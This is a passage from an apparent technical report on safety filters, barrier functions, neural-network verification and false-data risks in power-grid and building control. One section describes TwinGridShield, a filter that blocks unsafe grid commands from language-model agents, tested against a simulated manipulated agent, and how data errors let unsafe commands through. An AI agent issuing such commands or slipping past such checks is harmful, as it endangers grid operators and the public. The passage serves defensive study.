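For a room with a 26 °C limit, h can be 26 minus the temperature. At 25 °C, h is 1. With α = 0.5, h must be at least 0.5 at the next step, so the next temperature may be at most 25.5 °C. The following steps may reach 25.75 °C and then 25.875 °C, so the room can keep getting closer to 26 °C but never passes it. A smaller α allows less warming per step. With α = 0.1, the first step may reach only 25.1 °C. With α = 1, the only requirement is the original 26 °C limit.

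The same condition requires the room to cool if it is already too warm. At 27 °C, h is −1, so the next value of h must be at least −0.5, which means a temperature of 26.5 °C or less.

After n steps, the condition guarantees that h is at least (1 − α)ⁿ times its starting value. A room that starts within its limit therefore stays within it, as long as the equipment can always carry out an action that satisfies the condition. That is often not true in practice. Suppose strong sunshine would warm the room from 25 °C to 25.8 °C in the next half hour even with the cooling at full power. No available action would keep the room below 25.5 °C, so the filter has to relax its condition, and the room may pass 26 °C soon after. The sunlit living room in the Madrid trial was a similar case.

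### Barrier functions on simulated power grids

In *Power System CBFs*, Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026) tested barrier functions on detailed models of two standard test grids, one with four generators and one with ten generators and 39 buses. A filter based on these functions made small changes to the settings of the generators' ordinary voltage and speed controllers to keep voltages within 5% of normal and frequency within 0.5 Hz. The filter could also supervise a learned controller, but the tests did not include one.

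The filter could break its own condition at a price, so that it always had an answer even when no action could satisfy every limit. The effect is easy to calculate for the two heating plants. If κ is the weight on the squared violation, the filter leaves an overload of

4 / (2κ + 1) MW

or 1.3 MW for κ = 1 and 0.02 MW for κ = 100. A large weight makes the filter almost strict as long as the equipment can respond.

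The table converts the study's safety scores into the largest deviations from normal.

| Simulated event | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Four generators, demand rises 5% | Voltage 9.5% off | Voltage 3.4% off |
| Four generators, one disconnects | Frequency 0.66 Hz off | Frequency 0.62 Hz off |
| Ten generators, demand rises 15% | Voltage 16% off | Voltage 8% off |
| Ten generators, demand rises 20% | Voltage collapse after 2.6 seconds | Voltage 9% off, no collapse |
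| Ten generators, one disconnects | Within limits | Within limits, filter inactive |

Without the filter, four of these events broke a limit. The filter prevented only one of these violations, because in the other three events the generators' settings could not change far enough. It still reduced the harm in those three, halving one voltage deviation and preventing a collapse. The filter could not supervise voltages at buses without a generator, because it had no equipment there to adjust.

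Computing time is a further constraint. In the most severe case, the filter needed an average of 15 milliseconds, and up to 87, for each 20-millisecond step of the simulation. The filter also needs formulas derived in advance from the grid model. The derivation took seconds for the smaller grid and minutes for the 39-bus grid, but it did not finish in a practical time for a 140-bus grid. The North American model used in the attack studies had more than 5,000 buses.

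In *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026) designed a filter that runs separately in each inverter and uses only the local frequency and its rate of change. It approximates an ideal filter that would have to be calculated centrally because it needs data from the whole network.

They simulated a sudden 525 MW rise in demand on a version of the 39-bus grid and set a narrow frequency limit of 0.07 Hz either side of normal. The frequency at several inverters fell below this range without the filters and stayed within it with them. This held both with five inverters and five conventional generators and with seven inverters and three generators.

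The local filters failed in two other tests. When Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese capped the power that the inverters could add, two inverters reached their maximum, and the frequency at one of them fell below the limit. In the other test, the filters prevented every violation if they responded within about 0.012 seconds, but slower filters allowed violations that grew with the delay. These violations began at shorter delays in the detailed grid model than in the simplified one used to design the filters, so a test on the simplified model alone would have overstated the permissible delay.

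Measurement is also difficult because an inverter has to estimate how fast the frequency is changing, and calculating this directly from successive readings amplifies noise (*Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems*, 2026). Smoothing the readings reduces the noise but adds delay. The paper treats barrier functions for frequency and transmission-line flow as a research direction, not an established part of grid control.

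### What working systems keep outside the learned part

Google's data-center cooling is an early example of a learned system with separate checks. The program began in 2016 by giving recommendations to human operators. Gasparik, Gamble and Gao (2018) announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* that it now controlled the cooling directly.

Every five minutes, the program took readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. It chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use among those that met its safety constraints. It then sent the chosen actions to the data center, where the local control system verified them before carrying them out, according to Cooling Post. The same limits can therefore stop a bad action at two points, first when the program selects actions and again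 in equipment it does not control. ITOps Times counted eight safety mechanisms in all. ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI* reported that a human operator could also take over if an action seemed too risky. These accounts describe the system as it was in 2018 and do not cover its use today.

Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control equipment, has a learned controller at ENEOS Materials' chemical plant in Yokkaichi. It controls only a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. An initial run lasted 35 days, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Yokogawa's AI Is adopted at ENEOS Materials chemical plant*. After the controller had run the column for almost a year, Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials would officially adopt it. Yokogawa's later, undated *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that the controller is still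 in use as a routine part of operations.

Both systems show that learned control can work for long periods in industry. But each data center or plant has a single owner who can see all the equipment and decide which actions take priority. No single owner can do this for all the devices connected to a street cable or a national grid.

### When every filter approves

Suppose a cable can carry 20 MW and its present load is 16 MW, leaving 4 MW of spare capacity. Controllers at two sites on the cable each request another 4 MW. Each site's filter measures 4 MW of spare capacity, predicts that its own site's request will bring the load to exactly 20 MW, and approves it. Both sites then draw the extra power, adding 8 MW in total, and the cable carries 24 MW.

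Each filter was correct about its own site but treated the rest of the load as constant, when the load at the other site was also changing. The problem grows with the number of sites, because ten filters could approve 40 MW against the same 4 MW of headroom.

The filters may overcorrect at the next step. If both now measure a 4 MW overload and each removes 4 MW, the load returns to 16 MW. Both sites again measure 4 MW of headroom, and the cycle repeats, like the price swings described earlier.

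A barrier function helps only if it is restrictive enough for the number of sites. With α = 0.5, each site may use half the 4 MW headroom per step, so two sites can together reach the limit, and a third would cause an overload. N sites can together add N·α times the headroom, which is safe only if α is at most 1/N. With 10,000 homes, each could add at most 0.4 kW per step, too little to start a 5 kW heater even if all the other homes were idle.

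Fallbacks can cause a different kind of common failure. If thousands of filters have the same threshold and fallback, they may all switch their devices off or on together, as the German solar panels would have done at 50.2 Hz. This is an inference from the German case, not a measured effect of safety filters. Varied thresholds and gradual corrections, the remedies used for the panels, should reduce the risk.

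### Sharing the headroom

Filters can avoid approving the same capacity twice if each has a reserved share of it, if one program checks all the requests together, or if sites receive approval one at a time.

| Rule | Both sites request 4 MW | Only one site requests 4 MW | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 8 MW, overload | 4 MW | No protection for the shared limit |
| Reserved shares | 2 MW each | 2 MW | Unused capacity |
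| Central check | 2 MW each | 4 MW | Communication and computing time |
| One at a time | 4 MW and nothing | 4 MW | Waiting, and an advantage for the first site |

Reserved shares are the easiest to enforce because each site can treat its share as a local limit and needs no messages from the others. But capacity goes unused whenever a site does not need its share. Equal shares also work poorly for unequal sites, as the seven-building experiment showed.

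Dividing responsibility better has helped in simulations of robots. Robots that have to avoid one another share the responsibility for keeping apart, and a robot with several neighbors may be unable to meet all its demands at once, even if it could meet each one alone. Sah and Keshavan (2026), in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, divide the responsibility to leave the most constrained robot as much room as possible. In 160 simulations without their method, about 50% of control steps had no acceptable action, and 118 runs had a safety violation. In 160 simulations with it, those figures fell to 6.2% and 24 runs.

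No division can prevent violations if the limits together demand more than all the equipment can deliver. Sah and Keshavan's method calculates the size of this shortfall and can identify which interaction to relax. Relaxing that interaction solved the conflict in 94% of 52 cases. Their analysis also shows that making a barrier function less cautious can lower the demand but cannot increase what the equipment can deliver. The same reasoning applies to a room with too little cooling, but the numbers come from robots and don't show how often energy systems would face such conflicts.

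An auction can divide responsibility for shared constraints as conditions change. In *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (2025), which also concerns collision avoidance, each agent calculates the smallest correction that would make a shared constraint safe and uses it as a bid. Each agent then enforces only some of the constraints, with the aim of keeping the total correction across all agents small. For a cable, a site that could easily reduce its load would do so before one that could not. Bidding requires messages and time, and managing a limit shared by thousands of homes is a larger problem than keeping two robots apart.

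A central check can use the projection described earlier to bring all the requests within the limit together. It wastes no capacity, but it needs current data from every site and must return results in time. *Local Safety Filters for Networked Systems via Two-Time-Scale Design* (2026) argues that calculations based on the state of the whole system may be impractical at the speed safety requires. Kushwaha and Biron describe an intermediate arrangement in which each group of controllers has its own shield. Each shield then has less work to do, but a limit that spans several groups still requires coordination between them.

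Several buildings can also share information and use a common safety layer. *STEMS* (2025) combines learned controllers for multiple buildings with a barrier-function shield, and reports fewer safety violations, lower costs and lower emissions. It leaves large building networks and uncertain renewable generation to future work, so it does not yet show that such a shield would work across a city.

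If the check approves requests one at a time, it needs no formula for dividing the headroom. The first site receives 4 MW, the check updates the headroom to zero, and the second site has to wait. But at 10 milliseconds per approval, 10,000 homes take 100 seconds. The check also has to reserve each approved amount until the site uses it or gives it up, so that no other site receives the same capacity.

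The acceptable delay depends on the limit. A cable heats up gradually, so a check that takes a few seconds may be fast enough to protect it from overheating. Checks that protect frequency must be much faster, and the inverter filters needed to respond within about 12 milliseconds. Devices therefore need frequency rules that they can apply alone, and enough reserved power to follow them. Coordination is more practical for a cable, and the limits that network operators issue to connected sites can set each site's share.

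Strict checks can also bring a system to a standstill. Kushwaha and Biron list deadlock as an open problem for barrier-function filters, along with situations in which no action meets all the conditions. In a deadlock, every controller stays safe but none can make progress, as when two sites each wait for the other to release capacity.

These rules constrain only the devices that obey them, so the check has to reserve some headroom for devices that might not, as with the 500 heaters in the earlier example. The check cannot measure that headroom correctly if someone has falsified the data.

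## What formal verification can and cannot guarantee

Formal verification takes place before the equipment runs, unlike a safety filter, which checks actions during operation. Engineers use algebra or software to prove that a controller has some property in every case within a stated range, whereas a test covers only the cases somebody tried. The resulting proof, called a certificate, holds as long as its assumptions do.

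People use "verified" for three claims. The narrowest is that a neural network's output stays within a range for every input in a given set. A broader claim is that a controller and its plant (the equipment it controls) form a stable closed loop, which returns to normal after a disturbance. The broadest is that many such loops stay stable when they share a grid. None of these claims implies a broader one.

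### Bounding a network's output

A neural network consists of layers of small units. A typical unit adds up its inputs with different weights and replaces any negative result with zero. One such unit might compute

max(0, 2x − y + 0.5)

where x and y are measurements scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Then 2x lies between 0 and 2, and −y lies between −1 and 0, so the weighted sum lies between −0.5 and 2.5. Replacing negative values with zero leaves an output between 0 and 2.5. This short calculation covers every possible pair of inputs. Bound propagation repeats it through the whole network, using the output ranges of one layer as the input ranges of the next.

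Bound propagation produces valid ranges, but they become too wide because it treats the units in a layer as independent even though they share inputs. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. One unit computes x₁ + x₂ and another computes x₁ − x₂, so each output lies between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds them, x₂ cancels and the true result, 2x₁, also lies between −2 and 2. Bound propagation gives −4 to 4, twice the true width.

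Such errors can multiply from layer to layer. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used plain ranges for some units in the middle of a network, the final bounds moved by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one. The wider bounds were still correct, but bounds that loose rarely prove anything useful.

Better verifiers describe each layer with linear formulas in the original inputs, so x₂ cancels. They must still approximate the bend where a unit starts replacing negative values with zero. For the unit above, the usual approximation allows an output of up to 0.42 at the bend, where the true output is zero. The verifier can remove much of this error by splitting the input range. Where x is at least 0.25, the weighted sum is never negative, so the unit has no bend and the formula is exact. The verifier can then split the rest of the range again. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026),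 in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of these pieces at once.

Splitting may still take too long, because exact verification of such networks is NP-complete and no known method is fast in every case. A verifier with a time limit can therefore return "true", "false" or "unknown". *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) describes such a verifier and uses its answers to look for sets of states that an AI-controlled system can never leave.

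### What current verifiers can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual competition that compares verifiers on the same problems. The best of 13 tools settled about 94% of the 3,373 questions in the main track, either by proving the property or by finding an input that violates it. The table shows four of the problem sets.

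| Problem set | Parameters in the network | Inputs | Questions | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a simulated drone | 275 | 6 | 80 | 80 |
| Predicting how to run a power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 69 | 68 |
| Recognizing traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 45 | 36 |
| Classifying photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. For the largest network, the tools only had to check whether its answer stayed the same when a single photograph changed slightly, in some questions by one pixel. The tools settled 36 of the traffic-sign questions, all by finding counterexamples rather than proofs. The drone's network is tiny, but its proofs have to cover a whole region of positions and speeds, and only two tools completed any of them.

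In the power-grid problems, a neural network predicts how generators should run for a given demand. The verifier checks whether small changes in demand could make the prediction violate the power balance or a line, generator or voltage limit by more than a set tolerance. This is a useful check on a planning tool, but it covers a single prediction, not what the grid does over the following seconds.

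Verifiers also contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organizers counted as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. One unfinished tool gave 955 such answers, partly because of a bug in how it reported counterexamples. The overall winner gave one, and the runner-up, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, gave none. The organizers want tools to eventually produce proofs that other programs can check.

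Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers when they run the network, so a result very close to a limit may differ in practice.

Proving that a controller's output stays within a range is often of little use by itself, because ordinary code can enforce the range. If a heating program must never request water above 45 °C, one line of code can cap the request. Verification is more useful for properties that a cap cannot enforce, such as a guarantee that a lower grid frequency never makes the controller draw more power. Even then, the proof does not cover room temperature or grid frequency, which also depend on the equipment.

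### Proving that a controlled system settles

The usual way to prove stability is to find a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the system's target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step until the system reaches the target. For a ball rolling in a bowl with friction, energy is one such function, because it keeps falling until the ball comes to rest at the bottom.

In a heated room, let e be the difference between the temperature and its target, and let u be the correction that the controller makes:

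next e = e − u

If a neural network computes u, there may be no simple formula for it. But if engineers can prove that u always lies between 0.2e and 1.5e, then the next error lies between 0.8e and −0.5e. The size of the error, |e|, shrinks by at least 20% per step, so |e| is a Lyapunov function and the room returns to its target.

This proof uses only the band that contains u, which engineers can write as a quadratic constraint:

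(u − 0.2e) · (1.5e − u) ≥ 0

The constraint replaces the network, so the rest of the proof can use ordinary algebra. Engineers can apply the same idea to each unit inside a network. For example, a common unit computes tanh(v), which always lies between 0 and v. However, the proof must hold for every function that satisfies the constraint, so it can fail even when the actual controller is stable.

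The calculation must also include a term for disturbances. If sunshine or an open door can change the temperature by up to 0.1 °C per step, an error that starts within 0.5 °C stays there, because 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5. If the disturbance can reach 0.2 °C, the guaranteed limit rises to 1 °C. The tutorial by Li and colleagues shows more generally that if the Lyapunov function falls by a fraction κ per step and disturbances add at most v, the function never rises above its starting level, provided that level is at least v/κ.

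For complicated systems, developers may train a second neural network to act as the Lyapunov function. A verifier searches for states where the function does not decrease, and developers continue training with those counterexamples. The final check is essential, since tools refuted six of the 12 learned safety certificates in one of the competition's problem sets and proved the other six. Kushwaha and Biron list the validity of learned Lyapunov functions as an open problem because the functions are approximations and conditions may differ from those in training.

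Large systems are also hard to verify because the proof has to cover every combination of states. Dividing the range of each of six variables into ten parts gives a million boxes, and doing the same for 20 variables gives 10²⁰. Verifiers can handle many boxes at once, but the competition's drone and safety-certificate problems had at most six state variables, far fewer than a power grid has.

Stability does not guarantee that a system stays within its limits while recovering from a disturbance. A grid's frequency could fall low enough to trigger load shedding and still recover. Proving that the system stays within its limits requires a barrier function or a calculation of all the states it could reach. That calculation bounds the next state, then repeats with those bounds as the new starting range.

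Albustami and colleagues used reachable states to certify their barrier-function filter on models of the four-generator and 39-bus grids. The certificates cover forecast uncertainty but cannot extend to the harsher events described earlier, in which the filter failed to keep the grid within its limits. The theory also assumes smooth behavior between switching events, so it leaves out moments when a device reaches a hard limit or changes mode.

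### A certified neural controller for a microgrid

In *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*, Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to support the frequency of a microgrid (a small grid that can run by itself) with diesel generators and wind turbines. When the frequency falls, the network makes a turbine release some of the energy in its spinning rotor.

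The team first computed near-optimal actions for many sudden changes in demand, then trained the neural network to imitate them. They added a stability condition because an earlier, simple linear controller, trained by imitation alone, kept the first dip in frequency within the limit but then let the frequency swing out of control. With a stability condition, the frequency settled, but unlike the neural network, the linear controller could not imitate the best actions for disturbances of different sizes.

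The certificate applies to a linear model with four variables: the generator's speed, its mechanical power, its valve position and the speed of the turbine's rotor. The proof replaces each curved unit in the network with a band, as in the heating example. Training alternates between improving the imitation and meeting a condition that makes a quadratic Lyapunov function fall at every step. That condition contains no disturbance term, so meeting it proves that the model returns to balance if nothing disturbs it, but does not limit how far the frequency falls when demand jumps.

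| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The four-variable model returns to balance | Proof, without disturbances |
| Frequency stays above the limit in the four-variable model | Simulation, with some slight violations |
| One controller holds about 59.5 Hz in the detailed microgrid | Simulation of demand jumps of 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75 MW |
| Two controllers work together | Simulation |

In the detailed simulation, the controller limited the frequency drop after a 0.75 MW jump in demand to about 59.5 Hz, compared with about 59.35 Hz without it. Kamal and colleagues attribute the slight violations in the simpler model to imitation errors. They note that such short dips usually do not trigger load shedding, and that training with a stricter limit would leave room for them. In the detailed simulation, they set very small outputs of the network to zero, which the stability condition does not include.

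Training balances accurate imitation against a less cautious stability condition, so obtaining the certificate may reduce performance. The paper does not report by how much. Measuring the reduction would require a comparison with the same network trained without the condition.

Kamal and colleagues simulated one microgrid, in which two controllers that used only local measurements kept both generators within the limit. They conclude that controllers of this kind can guarantee performance without communicating, which would solve a long-standing problem of scale. Their evidence does not fully support that conclusion, because the proof covers only one controller.

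### Why separate certificates do not add up

Consider 500 devices on one network, each with a valid certificate that it can raise the voltage at a certain point by at most 0.0002 of the nominal value. If their effects add up, together they could raise it by

500 × 0.0002 = 0.1

or 10% of nominal. That is twice the usual margin of 0.05. Only 250 such devices fit within the margin, but no single device's certificate contains that number.

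If 500 devices each pushed the voltage up or down by 0.0002, independently and at random, the typical total would be 0.0002 × √500, or about 0.0045. Coordination can make the total 22 times as large without any device violating its certificate.

Stability can fail in the same way. Suppose a controller measures a voltage error e and makes a correction of 1.5e. The next error is −0.5e, half the size, so the loop is stable. If two such controllers correct the same error at once, the next error is

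e − 1.5e − 1.5e = −2e

and it doubles at every step. Each controller's proof was correct, but it left out the other controller, much as the two filters in the cable example both approved the same spare capacity. For N controllers that each correct k times the error, the combined loop is stable only if N·k is between 0 and 2.

### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Assume-guarantee reasoning combines separate proofs by making each one conditional on what the other parts do. Engineers call these conditional statements contracts. For the 500 devices, two kinds of contract would be enough:

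- If the voltage is within 5% of nominal, each device changes it by at most 0.0001 at the next step.
- If 500 devices each change the voltage by at most 0.0001, it stays within 5% of nominal.

Each contract relies on the other, but the argument avoids circularity by proceeding one step at a time. If the voltage starts within 5%, the devices' contracts limit their effects at the next step, and the network's contract then keeps the voltage within 5% at that step. The same reasoning applies to every later step for as long as the system runs. The proof needs a safe starting point, because without one the voltage and the devices' effects could both be outside their limits.

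This method lets engineers replace a device without repeating the whole proof if the new device meets the same contract. It requires a fixed maximum number of devices, a limit on each one's effect and a model of the network that connects them. It is also conservative because it must allow for all the devices pushing in the same direction. In this example, each device's allowance falls from 0.0002 to 0.0001.

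Albustami and colleagues cite earlier work that divides a power system into parts in this way and bounds what passes between them. Related work verified the voltages and stability of a standard 30-bus grid without simplifying its model. None of those proofs included a real-time safety filter.

### Passivity

Passivity can make a proof independent of the number of devices. A device is passive if it never releases more energy than it has taken in plus what it had stored at the start. In symbols, with u for its input, y for its output and S for its stored energy,

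S(end) − S(start) ≤ ∫ u·y dt

For an electrical device, u and y can be voltage and current, whose product is power. When passive devices exchange energy through a passive network, their total stored energy cannot rise without an outside supply. This total can serve as a Lyapunov function for the whole system. If the devices also dissipate some energy, as friction does in the bowl, the system settles. Engineers can then certify each device separately and connect any number of them.

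Many real devices do not meet the condition. Delay is one reason, and it explains why the two voltage controllers failed together. They acted in steps, each on a measurement that did not yet include the other's correction. If they responded continuously and instantly, the error would follow

de/dt = −(k₁ + k₂)·e

and adding controllers would only make it disappear faster.

Loads that hold their power constant are another difficulty because they draw more current when the voltage falls, which lowers the voltage further. A 2,300 W charger, for example, draws 10 amperes at 230 volts but about 10.5 at 220 volts.

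*Cluster-Based Distributed Small-Signal Stability Certificates for Grid-Forming Inverter Networks* (2026) gives a stability condition that each device can meet alone. It uses an energy-like function to study inverters that help set a grid's voltage and frequency. The frequency part of the model is stable if two settings of each inverter are positive, however many inverters there are. The voltage part needs additional limits on the settings. The frequency result applies to small disturbances and assumes that voltage and frequency do not affect each other.

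Passivity can guarantee that 500 devices settle, but they could settle at a voltage 10% above nominal. Keeping the voltage within 5% of nominal still requires a limit on the devices' combined effect.

### What the proofs take for granted

Coordinated manipulation affects the assumptions behind these proofs in different ways.

| Assumption | Which proofs need it | Effect of coordinated manipulation |
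|---|---|---|
| The verified program is the one running | All | False for devices that someone else controls |
| The model of the plant is accurate | Stability and limits | May fail if large changes trigger relays or device limits that the model omits |
| Sensors give true readings | Stability and limits | False if the manipulation includes measurements |
| The number of devices and each one's effect have known maximums | Combined limits | The number may be right, but manipulated devices can exceed their promised effect |
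| Disturbances stay below a stated size | Limits during a disturbance | False if the combined change is larger |

A load-altering attack can break the last assumption without touching the verified controllers or their sensors. Engineers normally choose the maximum disturbance from weather, forecast errors or the failure of a large component. Sweden's forecast flexible capacity for 2030 far exceeds the largest single loss that the Nordic reserves cover. If someone coordinates enough of that capacity, every certified controller may work as proved while the grid leaves the range that the proofs cover.

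A proof of a network's output range holds for every input in the set it covers, including false ones, as long as the device still runs the verified network. But an output within the permitted range can still be the wrong response to actual conditions.

Engineers can include some manipulation in a proof by treating the affected devices as part of the disturbance and reserving part of the margin for them, as with the 500 heaters earlier, but the margin runs out quickly. If the hardware lets each of the 500 devices change the voltage by 0.0004, then 125 manipulated devices could use the whole 0.05 margin, leaving none for the other 375.

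### Using the assumptions as alarms

Supporters of verification can reply that other methods also rest on assumptions, and that a proof at least makes its assumptions explicit. Albustami and colleagues point out that engineers now check grid controllers almost entirely by simulating a few chosen events. Simulation also needs an accurate model, and it doesn't establish how a controller will behave in events that weren't simulated.

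A conditional proof gives an operator a list of things to monitor, including how many devices are connected, how large disturbances are, how closely the plant follows its model, and whether the plant is still in the region that the certificate covers. In the heating example, even if the room were still comfortable, a measured error above 0.5 °C would mean that either the disturbance had exceeded 0.1 °C per step or the controller, the model or a sensor did not match the assumptions.

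This reply is persuasive for conditions that change slowly, such as the number of devices on a street cable. After a large loss, there are only seconds to correct the grid's frequency, so an alarm helps only if it triggers an automatic fallback that doesn't rely on the assumption that has just failed. The accuracy of sensor readings is the hardest assumption to monitor, because the alarm itself depends on measurements.

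## When the controller and its safety check rely on the same false data

A grid operator cannot measure everything, so its computers combine measurements, forecasts and records into a state estimate, which is a calculation of the voltages and power flows across the network. Controllers use this estimate to choose actions, and safety filters use it to check those actions. If the estimate is wrong, a controller may propose a dangerous action, and a filter that works as designed may approve it.

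### How operators calculate a state estimate

Suppose a line feeds two streets. The streets' meters read 6.1 and 4.2 MW, and a meter on the line reads 10.0 MW. The streets add up to 10.3 MW, so at least one reading is slightly wrong. The estimator looks for the two loads, a and b, that best fit all three readings by minimizing

(a − 6.1)² + (b − 4.2)² + (a + b − 10.0)²

The estimates are 6.0 and 4.1 MW, a total of 10.1 MW. Each reading differs from its estimate by 0.1 MW, a difference engineers call a residual.

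A real estimator does the same for the voltage at every bus, and it can calculate all the power flows from those voltages. It also divides each squared residual by the square of that measurement's typical error, so accurate measurements have more influence. A reading with a typical error of 1% counts 900 times as much as a forecast of the same quantity with a typical error of 30%.

For a network with n buses, the estimator has to find 2(n − 1) numbers, a voltage magnitude and a phase angle for every bus except one reference bus, and it needs more measurements than that to do so. Distribution networks have too few, as *Sensitivity Quantification for Distribution System State Estimation* (2026) explains, so operators fill the gaps with "pseudo-measurements", such as a forecast of each street's electricity use.

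### What bad-data detection looks for

If the first street's meter fails and reads 9.1 MW, the best fit moves to 8.0 and 3.1 MW, and every residual grows from 0.1 to 1.1 MW. Operators usually run two tests for faulty measurements. One adds up the squared residuals, and the other finds the residual that is largest relative to its expected size. *JuliaGrid* (2025) describes an open-source estimation program that uses the second test and removes the measurement with the largest such residual if it exceeds a threshold.

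In the street example, all three residuals are equally large, so the operator would know that a reading was wrong but not which one. Without the meter on the line, the operator would not know that any reading was wrong, because nothing would contradict the 9.1 MW.

Both tests look for disagreement between measurements, so they can miss an error that no other measurement contradicts, or several false readings that are consistent with each other. Distribution networks are particularly exposed because their rough forecasts rarely conflict with a false reading.

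Outdated records can also make an estimate unusable. On 14 August 2003, the day of a major blackout in the United States and Canada, the state estimator at MISO, which coordinated much of the Midwestern grid, stopped giving usable results because its model still included a line that was out of service. An analyst corrected the record but forgot to turn the automatic calculation back on. When staff restarted it, it failed again because a second line had since disconnected. A MISO operator believed that this line was working until a call to the neighboring grid operator established that it was not. The estimator returned to normal about two minutes before the failures began to spread out of control.

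At FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility where the blackout began, the alarm system had failed without the operators noticing. Other companies phoned with independent, correct reports of trouble, but the operators discounted them because they conflicted with the outdated data on their own screens.

The US energy regulator FERC and NERC later visited nine control rooms to study such problems. *Real-time Assessments* (Calhoun and Thiry, 2021) summarizes the advice that followed. Operators should use redundant data to judge the quality of their live data. They also need to work out how to tell a data fault from a model fault, and when to switch from the state estimator to another method.

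### Why agreement can prove little

If a controller and its filter each miss 5% of dangerous actions for unrelated reasons, both miss only 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If both miss the same 5% because they read the same false measurement, the filter catches none of the dangerous actions the controller misses. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, calls this a shared-evidence failure. A wrong record has the same effect, even without an attacker.

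*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) presents an earlier filter that shows how much depends on the data. The filter is designed for language-model agents, programs in which a language model decides which software tools to use and what commands to send. Like the shields described above, it blocks commands that would overload a line, split the network or break another stated limit.

Rafy tested the filter on a 14-bus grid, using a random command generator in place of a language model. In 500 trials simulating a manipulated agent, the generator proposed 421 unsafe commands, and the filter released none of them. A simpler screen that looked for suspicious phrases let 210 through.

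Rafy acknowledges that the perfect score shows only that the program followed its own rule, because the same grid model decided which commands counted as unsafe. Rafy therefore repeated the test with errors in the filter's data. The table gives the share of unsafe commands that the filter approved.

| Size of error | Measured loads off by up to this much | Real line ratings lower than recorded by this much |
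|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 16.9% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 30.1% |

Errors in the loads did less harm than errors in the line ratings because some were too high and others too low, so they partly canceled, while the rating errors all overstated the lines' capacity. A safety margin on every rating would help, but it would also block some safe commands. The ratings were invented for the test, so the percentages do not describe a real grid.

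### Checking the claim with independent meters

Operators of distribution networks limit how much power some solar systems may export, and they commonly have to decide whether to approve a request to raise the limit for a group of them. Xia studied a filter for this decision, where the risk is that the extra export pushes the local voltage above 105% of nominal.

The simulated network has 123 buses and 26 solar systems with a total capacity of 8.13 MW. One simulation represented the true grid, which the filters had no access to, and a second represented the operator's model, built from records. The filters evaluated 1,654 requests, and Xia chose the size of each so that the true voltage would end up slightly above or below the upper limit.

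The usual filter estimates the present voltages, runs the bad-data tests and adds the voltage rise its model predicts. It approves the request if the result is within the limit. Its data on the solar systems comes from the systems themselves, through their manufacturers' or aggregators' computers. Xia's filter adds two checks, which follow from three design rules.

1. **Check the safety claim, not the estimate.** The filter reads four customers' smart meters, which report through a separate channel, and adds the predicted rise to each reading. Suppose the estimate at a house is 103.7% of nominal, the meter reads 104.2% and the predicted rise is 1.1 points. The estimate leads to 104.8% and approval, but the meter leads to 105.3% and refusal. Merely comparing the meter with the estimate might not raise an alarm, because a difference of 0.5 points could be ordinary meter error.
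2. **Choose the meters and predict the rise from information that false data cannot influence.** The filter reads the meters where the model predicts the largest rise. If it chose those with the highest estimated voltage, false data could steer it away from the house in danger.
3. **Test the model with a small trial.** The filter first allows a quarter or half of the requested increase and compares the measured change in voltage with the predicted one. This can reveal a wrong record. A constant error in a meter does not matter here, because it cancels when the filter subtracts the earlier reading from the later one.

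The first rule leads to a bound on how large an undetected violation can be. Let v be the true voltage before the action, e the meter's error and r the predicted rise. The filter approves only if

v + e + r ≤ limit + τ

where τ is any tolerance the operator allows. If the true rise exceeds the prediction by at most η, then

true voltage afterwards ≤ limit + τ − e + η

If the tolerance is zero, a meter reads 0.3 points too low and the prediction is off by 0.08 points, the voltage could reach 105.38%, regardless of what the solar systems reported. These errors are typical values in Xia's simulation, not maximums, so larger violations are possible but less likely. The bound applies only where the filter reads a meter, and only if false data cannot distort the prediction by more than η.

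### What the independent check achieved

The false data in Xia's main test changed only the reports from the solar systems. The usual filter approved 95% of the unsafe requests when it relied on this data, but would have refused 99% of them without it. The false data also had little effect on the bad-data tests. In the typical case, it raised the total in the first of these tests by 0.9, far less than the rise of about 30 needed to trigger an alarm.

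| Filter | Unsafe requests approved under false data | Safe requests refused with correct data |
|---|---|---|
| Usual filter | 95% | 3% |
| Usual filter with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| Usual filter with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Second reading from the solar systems | 94% | 3% |
| Four smart meters, compared with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Four smart meters, claim recalculated | 3.2% | 21% |
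| Same, with the trial | 3.1% | 22% |

Querying the solar systems again was useless because the second response was as false as the first. A safety margin large enough to help also blocked every safe request.

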